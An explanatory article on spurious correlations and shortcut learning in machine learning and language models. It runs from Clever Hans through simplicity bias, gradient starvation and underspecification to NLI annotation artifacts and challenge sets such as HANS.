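# Spurious correlations and characteristically non-human errors in large language models

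## What are spurious correlations and non-human errors?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from statistical regularities in text. Some of those regularities usually point to the right answer but have no reliable connection to it, and a model that relies on them can fail in ways that surprise its users. In an extreme case from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as questions about where a city is. Most nonsense sentences in the paper's controlled experiments did not have this effect, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

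When a model makes a mistake, it is easy to confuse the question of whether the model relied on a misleading pattern with the question of whether a person would have made the same mistake.

### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in yellow deserts, so the color of the ground correlates with the label in the developer's collection. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that a program trained on such a collection tends to label a cow in the desert as a camel.

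A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but fails when conditions change. An example is the link between grass and the label "cow" in photos where cows usually stand on grass. The correlated feature, grass, is called the cue. The core feature is the property of the input that actually determines the right answer, which here is the animal. A program that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is using a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a cue instead of the core feature and works only while the two occur together. The shortcut fails under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, if the new photos show cows on a beach, for example. In text, the cue can be a word, a sentence pattern or a format.

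*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, formally distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which are in the model. A model trained on thousands of pictures of cows on grass could still recognize cows by the animal rather than the grass, so finding a spurious correlation in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it. Which feature counts as spurious also depends on the task. When sorting the same photographs by habitat, the ground is the core feature and the animal is the spurious cue.

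Researchers disagree about how to define "spurious". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as one involving a feature that occurs with more than one label, so a model that predicts one label from it will get the others wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. The objection seems right, and perfect correlations are more worrying because the data can't reveal the problem. If every cow in a collection of pictures stands on grass, no picture in it can show that a model is relying on the grass to identify cows.

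Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation in which neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The size of the tide and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, so the correlation is spurious in this sense but stable enough to be useful for prediction. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. In the largest group, 126 papers, the criterion was whether the correlation carries over to new data, as in the definition above. In others it was whether the feature was relevant to the task or whether using it did harm, and in 53 it was whether a human would use the same correlation. This last criterion merges the two questions that the Paris example raises.

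Ye and colleagues describe a higher-stakes example, in which programs for recognizing pneumonia relied on metal markers in chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals place these markers in slightly different positions, so a marker's position can indicate which hospital took the X-ray, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. A program can use this pattern to score reasonably well while learning little about diseased lungs, but the pattern doesn't help with scans from a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

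### Clever Hans

The method for detecting shortcuts is older than computers. In 1904, a horse named Hans was famous in Berlin because its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught it arithmetic, reading, the calendar and music. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and did so for strangers even when von Osten was away, so fraud seemed unlikely. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for deliberate tricks and found none.

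Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran a series of experiments in October and November, which he reported in detail in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; first published in German in 1907). In one series, he showed the horse number cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

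Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on something he could see in the questioner. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Hans also tapped faster for large numbers, which admirers took as a sign of intelligence, but he did so because von Osten bent further forward when the number was large.

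Pfungst also tested Hans with a misleading cue. After asking him to add 3 and 4, Pfungst stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. In the terms used for the cows, the head movement was the cue, the sum was the core feature, and "tap until the head goes up" was the shortcut. Both halves of the experiment support this explanation. Hans lost his ability when Pfungst removed the cue but kept the problem the same, and he followed the cue when it conflicted with the problem. Researchers who study language models run similar tests using counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes to an input that alter either the cue or the core feature and leave the other unchanged.

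Removing a cue completely is hard. Von Osten first offered a cushion tied to the side of the horse's face, then blinders that were too small. With the small blinders, the observers often could not tell whether Hans had peeked, and he answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as blindfolded trials would have concluded that the horse did not need to see. In a calendar test, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. Hans gave no more correct answers once the experimenters moved on to more distant dates.

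*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated failures were cases of one problem, shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple connected units, trained by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers.

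Their own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned a rule about location. A rule about shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would a rule based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

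Ordinary testing cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same correlations. Similarly, asking Hans more questions would not have exposed his method while he could see a questioner who knew the answers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data but still have well-defined right answers. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no right answer, so it would not be a fair test question, but the reply "France" is a clear sign that something other than the question's meaning produced it.

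Geirhos and colleagues also adapt a rule of caution from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who in 1903 advised against explaining an animal's behavior by higher mental processes when lower ones would do. By their version, nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain the result. They put the burden of proof on anyone who claims such an ability, but do not deny that networks can acquire one.

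### How a language model learns

The cow program learns from pictures that people have labeled. A language model first learns from text without such labels. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a sequence. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The model answers a question by continuing the text that contains it.

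Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the connections in the network to make the actual next token a little more probable. The model can learn to use anything in the preceding text that helps it predict, whether a core feature or a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point about training objectives in general, noting that neither labeling images nor predicting tokens prevents a model from using shortcuts.

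Developers then shape how the model responds through further training, called post-training. They may show it examples of good answers to instructions, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer verifies as correct.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares one with a model that answers immediately, using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and made up reasons why each line fitted. The reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the lines, and chose the coffee bean.

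Earlier, less capable language models also used shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT, a widely used model at the time, which was tested on choosing the right line of argument. Spotting the word "not" was enough to beat chance on that dataset. When researchers removed such superficial correlations from the data, BERT's performance dropped to chance, much as Hans failed at arithmetic when nobody present knew the answer.

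### What makes an error non-human

A non-human error is one that people rarely make on the same task. It can be rare because of where it occurs. For example, a network that otherwise recognizes cows well may miss a cow on a beach, but few people would. People also react faster to an object in its expected place, but Geirhos and colleagues note that human judgments suffer much less when the familiar context is missing. To compare two solvers' errors, researchers measure error consistency, which is how much more often both fail on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

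An error can also be odd because of the wrong answer itself. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might describe a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". People can misjudge a landscape, but they rarely see sheep that aren't there. The answer "France" is similar, since most people would ask what the question meant.

Other errors are strange only because the same system can do much harder things. Small children often miscount objects, but miscounting is much stranger in a system that answers graduate-level science questions. In early 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the expert assessment, gave counting objects as an example of a simple task that such systems failed. The assessment itself calls such uneven abilities "jagged".

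All three comparisons need actual people as a reference, and people differ. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that some central findings about visual perception look substantially different in other societies. An error that is rare among students at one university may therefore not be rare among people in general.

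### Why the two ideas need separate evidence

A shortcut can produce an error that people also make. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions to use gender as a cue and favor men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. People also take shortcuts. A student who memorizes a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam without being able to use the material anywhere else.

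Non-human errors can occur without a shortcut. A person reading a word sees each letter, but a model may receive the word as one or two tokens. It can therefore miscount the letters even if nothing in its training data suggested the wrong number.

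## Why does training on correlations teach the wrong ones?

Training rewards a model for predicting the right answers in its data, and a cue can earn that reward as easily as a core feature. Most developers use a procedure known as empirical risk minimization. They choose a loss, which is a number measuring how bad a single prediction is, and adjust the model to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

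average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of examples, x is an input, y is its right answer, f(x) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the loss. A common choice for ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is then about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%. Pretraining has the same form, with the preceding text as x and the actual next token as y.

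The formula has no term for why a feature occurs with an answer. Ye and colleagues point out that if a spurious feature correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn, the trained model will prioritize it. The average can also hide the resulting errors. If 2 of 100 cow photographs show sand instead of grass, a program that gets only those two wrong still scores 98%. So researchers often also report the worst-group loss, which is the average loss on the group of examples where the model performs worst.

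### A cue that predicts better than the core feature

For some datasets, the best possible predictor has to rely on the cue. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, and a cue matches the label in 95% of training cases. The core feature determines the label, but the model's imperfect reading of it matches the label in only 90% of cases. Given the label, the two kinds of mismatch are independent. The table gives the share of each kind of case in training, and then in use if the cue has become random.

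| | In training | In use, with a random cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right, core reading right | 85.5% | 45% |
| Cue right, core reading wrong | 9.5% | 5% |
| Cue wrong, core reading right | 4.5% | 45% |
| Cue wrong, core reading wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

When the cue and the core reading conflict in training, the cue is right about 68% of the time (odds of 19 to 9). The best predictor for the training data therefore follows the cue in every conflict and is right 95% of the time overall. The core reading affects only the predictor's confidence, which is over 99% when the two agree and about 68% when they don't.

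Once the cue is random, this predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, while the core reading alone would still give 90%. The cue and the core reading now conflict in half of all cases, and in those the predictor is right only 10% of the time, although its confidence is still 68%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a structural failure. One of their examples is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have used information that wasn't in the photograph. The ink could therefore make a diagnosis more accurate than even an excellent reading of the lesion alone. But a program meant to help with diagnosis can't rely on a doctor having already marked the cancer.

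More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because following the cue is the correct solution to the task as the developers set it. A more accurate reading of the core feature would help. If the model's reading matched the label in more than 95% of training cases, the model would follow the core feature when it conflicted with the cue.

### Simplicity bias

A model can also rely on a cue instead of the core feature because the cue is easier to learn, even when it is equally or less predictive. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. Researchers have often used it to explain why large networks usually work on new examples, even though they have the capacity to memorize random labels.

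In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) imagine a program that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule about color is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule about shape is more complicated but almost perfect. They then built artificial data in which each feature is a number, and measured a feature's simplicity by how many cuts were needed to separate the two classes. One feature needed a single cut, because one class had positive values and the other negative. Others needed four, because the classes alternated in five bands. Each feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

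The trained networks used only the one-cut feature. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling only one set of features across examples, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, likewise relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

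In another version, the simple feature was blurred so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex ones still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. Unlike in the ink example, the shortcut made the networks less accurate even on data like their training data.

These datasets separate simple from complex features much more cleanly than real text does. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews several studies that suggest transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, also favor simple functions. In one, models similar to BERT learned simple functions first. In another, Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed that transformers have difficulty learning functions whose output is sensitive to small changes in the input. One example is whether a text contains an even number of commas, since adding one comma anywhere changes the answer.

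A model can usually predict the next token in ordinary text in several ways, such as from a memorized phrase, a common sentence pattern or the general topic. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that the loss drops as soon as the model has learned one of these, even if it has not learned the features that require understanding or reasoning. A low loss is therefore weak evidence about which features the model uses.

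### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can also slow the learning of others. Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. For a task with two labels, the usual logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label.

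The gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start of training, the margin m is about 0, so this probability is about 0.5. If the network quickly learns a cue that raises the margin to 3, the probability falls to about 0.05. The same factor scales the adjustments for every feature in that example, so the adjustment for a slower-to-learn feature is now about a tenth of what it was at the start. At a margin of 6, it is about a two-hundredth.

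*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its setting, all examples of one class contain a first feature, and only some also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Yet the trained network lacks confidence about an example that contains only the second feature.

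*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when two features are linked during training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof applies to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their connection strengths. The paper also trained an ordinary network of 500 units to separate two curved groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network learned to use mainly the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard techniques against overfitting changed this.

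If the dominant feature remains reliable in use, starvation can help by keeping the network from fitting weaker features that are only noise.

Its severity also depends on how many training examples contradict the cue. In the two-label example, a cue that is right 95% of the time justifies a margin of about 3. When the cue is wrong, relying on it gives a margin of about −3 and a remaining error of 0.95. These exceptions are only 5% of cases, but they contribute as much total remaining error as the other 95%, and they push the network toward the core feature.

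### A proof for a small network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove how this competition unfolds in a simple setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. The other numbers are noise. The network has two layers, and its connection strengths start at very small random values.

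In the first phase, the network's outputs are close to zero, so the remaining error is about 0.5 on every example. The connections to the cue soon line up in the direction that helps prediction and then grow exponentially. The connections for the XOR rule grow at a similar proportional rate, but the cue has a large head start because it is useful on its own. By the end of this short phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the cue.

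The second phase takes up most of training. The network is now confident on the majority of examples, where the cue is right, so the cue's growth slows. The growing cue also exponentially suppresses learning of the XOR rule.

The main theorem covers only extremely strong cues. As the number of inputs, d, grows, the share of exceptions must shrink toward zero faster than 1/log(d). The network then almost always follows the cue, whether the cue is right or wrong, even at the point where it would have learned XOR without the cue. *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) established that point by proving that a similar network can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors.

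No full proof covers the case where the share of exceptions stays fixed, at 5% for example. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. The connections to the cue grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Some neurons came to use the cue and others the core feature, and the network never completely forgot the cue.

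They also prove that in an idealized single neuron, the core feature eventually overtakes the cue. Before that, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) × ln((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so cutting the share of exceptions fiftyfold slows growth about twentyfold. In this setting, the network learns the cue first, but the proof that it stays dependent on the cue applies only when exceptions are vanishingly rare.

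### Underspecification

A model may learn the cue even when the training data don't favor it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may rely on different features, such as shape or location in the pictures of stars and moons, and may behave differently after a distribution shift.

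To distinguish this from a structural failure, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the initial connections. All the models should fail in the same way if the best predictor for the data had to use a cue, but some should fail more than others if the data left open whether to use it.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and trained each version further in 20 separate runs, producing 100 models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on test items from the same kinds of text as the training data. The researchers then used stress tests, including one in which sharing many words was no longer a sign that one sentence followed from the other. Scores varied far more on most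 of these tests.

Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to which models would do well on the stress tests. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the word-sharing test was only 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was somewhat higher for a few tests, reaching 0.43 for one with spelling errors. Stress-testing one trained model is therefore not a reliable way to predict how others trained the same way will do.

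In another experiment, they studied a program that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered, and the degree of dependence varied with the random seed and the type of network. Unlike the ink on the skin lesions, the times could be left out of training without lowering accuracy on ordinary data, at least in a preliminary test.

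### Association and intervention

All of these explanations depend on somebody being able to tell the cue from the core feature. This is easy with cows and grass, but researchers disagree about how to do it for words.

Eisenstein (2022) takes a causal approach in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using hypothetical restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", written by people who like pizza and dislike sushi. Their tastes influence both the food they name and the adjective they choose, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. This is confounding, in which a common influence makes two things go together. If 90% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, the association is P(positive | pizza) = 0.9.

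An intervention changes one word and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, to see whether the label changes. In causal notation, the probability that the label is positive after the word is changed to "sushi" is P(positive | do(word = sushi)). "The sushi was amazing" is still positive, so the food has no effect on the label, even though it helps to predict it. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does change the label. These are the two kinds of counterfactual edit described earlier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the first an invariance test, because the model's answer should stay the same, and the second a sensitivity test, because it should change.

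Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the much stricter view that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. A competent reader looks at the whole context, knowing that "amazing" can also appear in a negative review, for example through negation or sarcasm. In an ideal dataset for testing understanding, no single word would make either label more likely.

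They also explain why collecting more data doesn't produce such a dataset. Suppose that when writers produce a negative example containing "amazing", they discard it with probability r and start again. The positive share of examples with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r) instead of one half. If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, however many examples they write. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. In SNLI, a widely used dataset for natural language inference, Gardner and colleagues found statistically clear correlations even for words as ordinary as "for", "to" and "near".

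Models had learned from these correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words with no other text to a model trained on SNLI. On average, words with strong statistical links to a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with weak links.

Eisenstein objects that "pizza" and "amazing" should not be treated alike, because a reviewer might well dislike pizza but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. He also shows that the ideal dataset, in which no single word predicts the label, is unrealistic. Even in a toy language with a food, a verb and an adjective, the reviewers' tastes must be balanced, and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews must contain a negation. Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone would then predict the label, even though changing either one reverses the meaning of the sentence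 and therefore its label.

Two other papers from the same year show that neither test settles every case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label depends on many of the features that researchers call spurious, so a model should not ignore them completely. Negation is a plausible example, since "not" often changes the answer but can't determine it alone. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) finds that the strict view is hard to limit to single words. If correlations with single words are spurious, so are correlations with some combinations of words, because a model that can exploit the former can exploit some of the latter.

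Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real movie reviews, but they want to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for predicting when a model will fail, because a change of reviewers can easily break the link between "pizza" and the label but is much less likely to break the link between "amazing" and the label. Applying this distinction requires knowledge of the task, since the correlations in the data don't show which words affect the label.

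### Why learning correlations does not guarantee failure

Training on correlations doesn't inevitably lead to failure, because the core feature also correlates with the right answer. The same training procedure will favor the core feature if it predicts the answer better than the spurious features do, which depends on the data.

In the example with two labels, suppose the developers add data from a second source, where the cue is random and the core feature is still right 90% of the time. If the second source makes up a share q of the data, the cue's overall accuracy is 95% − 45% × q, which falls below 90% once q is more than one ninth. Above that share, a predictor that can't distinguish the sources is most accurate when it follows the core feature whenever the two disagree, although the cue still works in most of the data.

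The amount of data also affects whether a model learns a shortcut or the core rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description includes the bits needed to state a rule, plus bits for each example, with more needed when the rule predicts that example badly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and needs 0.3 bits per example, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 per example. The shortcut gives the shorter description below 4,500 examples, and the core rule does above that. More varied data can lower this threshold by making the shortcut predict less well.

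More data from biased writers leaves the bias in place, but a larger dataset can still lead the model to learn the core rule if that rule predicts better than the cue. If the cue predicts better, as in the original 95% and 90% example, adding more of the same data won't help.

Marty and colleagues tested their account by having networks sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those above it. The digit's shape was the core feature and its color was a simple cue. Each image also had a small watermark from a set of patterns specific to its source. With more data, the networks came to rely on different features, in the predicted order. The experiment used artificial image data, so it supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how much text a language model would need.

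The theory also predicts that too much data can be harmful. With enough examples, a model benefits from memorizing the watermarks, which reveal where an image came from and therefore how far to trust the other cues. The same could happen in the example with two sources. If 20% of the data come from the second source, a model that uses only the core feature is right 90% of the time. A model that can recognize the source could follow the cue in the first and the core feature in the second, and be right 94% of the time. If it were given new cases that looked like the first source but had a random cue, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

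## Which features of wording mislead language models, and how is this shown?

Researchers planted the cues in the swan, star and colored-digit examples themselves, but in ordinary text they must first find a cue and then show that a model uses it. Known cues include single words, sentence length, words shared between two sentences, negation, grammatical patterns and mentions of a related topic. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test.

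| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence against a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial input | Researchers hide a part of the input that the answer depends on | The rest of the input and the labels | A classifier trained on the rest does no better than always giving the most common answer |
| Challenge set | The cue often points to the wrong answer | The task and the kind of sentence | The model does equally well whether the cue is right or wrong |
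| Planted cue | Researchers add a cue to the training data | The right answers | The model does equally well when the cue is missing or reversed |
| Counterfactual edit | The cue in a single input | The right answer and, as far as possible, everything else | The model's answer stays the same |

### Answering from half the question

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral (neither). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to choose the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses in SNLI. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset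 with more varied texts, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with a baseline of 35%.

These giveaways came from how online workers wrote the hypotheses when they were shown a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. For entailment, they often made the premise vaguer, replacing a dog with an "animal" or a beach with "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added details such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason for what someone was doing. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since they included an example in which two dogs running through a field became "There are animals outdoors". Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

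Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models relied heavily on the giveaways. This is plausible, but items without an obvious giveaway may also be harder to understand.

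When language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, the labels were easier to guess from the hypotheses alone. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A version of BERT given only the new hypotheses labeled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

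A high score on partial input shows that a model could succeed without the premise, but a model that sees the premise may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do so with counterfactual edits. They chose examples that simple models had labeled correctly, many of them from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the right label changed. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

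Any giveaways in the hypothesis still pointed to the old label, so a model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave the new label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, but for only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment, its worst result. It was clearly using the premise, though the giveaways still misled it at times. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on cues in only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

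A low score on partial input does not prove that a dataset is free of spurious cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where only the two words together reveal the label. A classifier that sees only one sentence cannot detect this cue, but a model that sees both can get every answer right by learning the code.

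The difference between a cue that is available and one that a model uses also matters for newer systems. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which a model reads a log of another AI system's work and identifies the step that caused it to fail. The developers of one such test had inserted an error at a known step. In 310 of 311 logs from a system playing a text game, the written reasoning stopped right after the error. Choosing the last step with any written reasoning, regardless of its content, was therefore correct 99.7% of the time.

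This cue identified the error almost perfectly in these logs, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56% to 59%, which suggests that they weren't using it. To check, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step after the error, so that the reasoning ran to the end of the log. Of the three models' 536 correct answers, only one moved to the last step of the log, so the models hardly followed the cue.

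### Sentences that break the shortcut

A challenge set tests a particular suspicion about what a model has learned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

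Their test set, called HANS, covers three versions of this rule:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order, as in the example of the actor and the judge.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept", but does not say that the artist slept.

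McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The premise always contained every word of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs were entailments. A model that relied on shared words would therefore get the entailments right and the other pairs wrong, while one that understood the sentences should do about equally well on both.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the people, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

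The training data did little to steer the models away from the lexical overlap rule. MultiNLI contained 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could account for them with a second shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the original data was a large part of the problem.

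McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the sentences were simply difficult by giving some of them to 95 online workers. These workers got only 76% right, compared with 92% for workers in an earlier study on ordinary MultiNLI examples. But McCoy's workers did about as well when the answer was entailment (75%) as when it was not (77%), so unlike the models, they did not systematically favor entailment.

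Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, repeated these tests with larger models that had not been specially trained on MultiNLI. They also added three possible cues: irrelevant negations, irrelevant phrases in different positions, and an old-fashioned biblical style. The table gives some of the models' accuracies when they answered directly. The three middle rows include only pairs where following the cue gives the wrong answer, and guessing between the two possible labels would score 50%.

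| | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI examples | 85.6% | 76.2% | 54.3% |
| Lexical overlap | 100.0% | 97.7% | 42.2% |
| Subsequence | 73.5% | 48.6% | 6.0% |
| Constituent | 80.0% | 47.2% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 54.6% |

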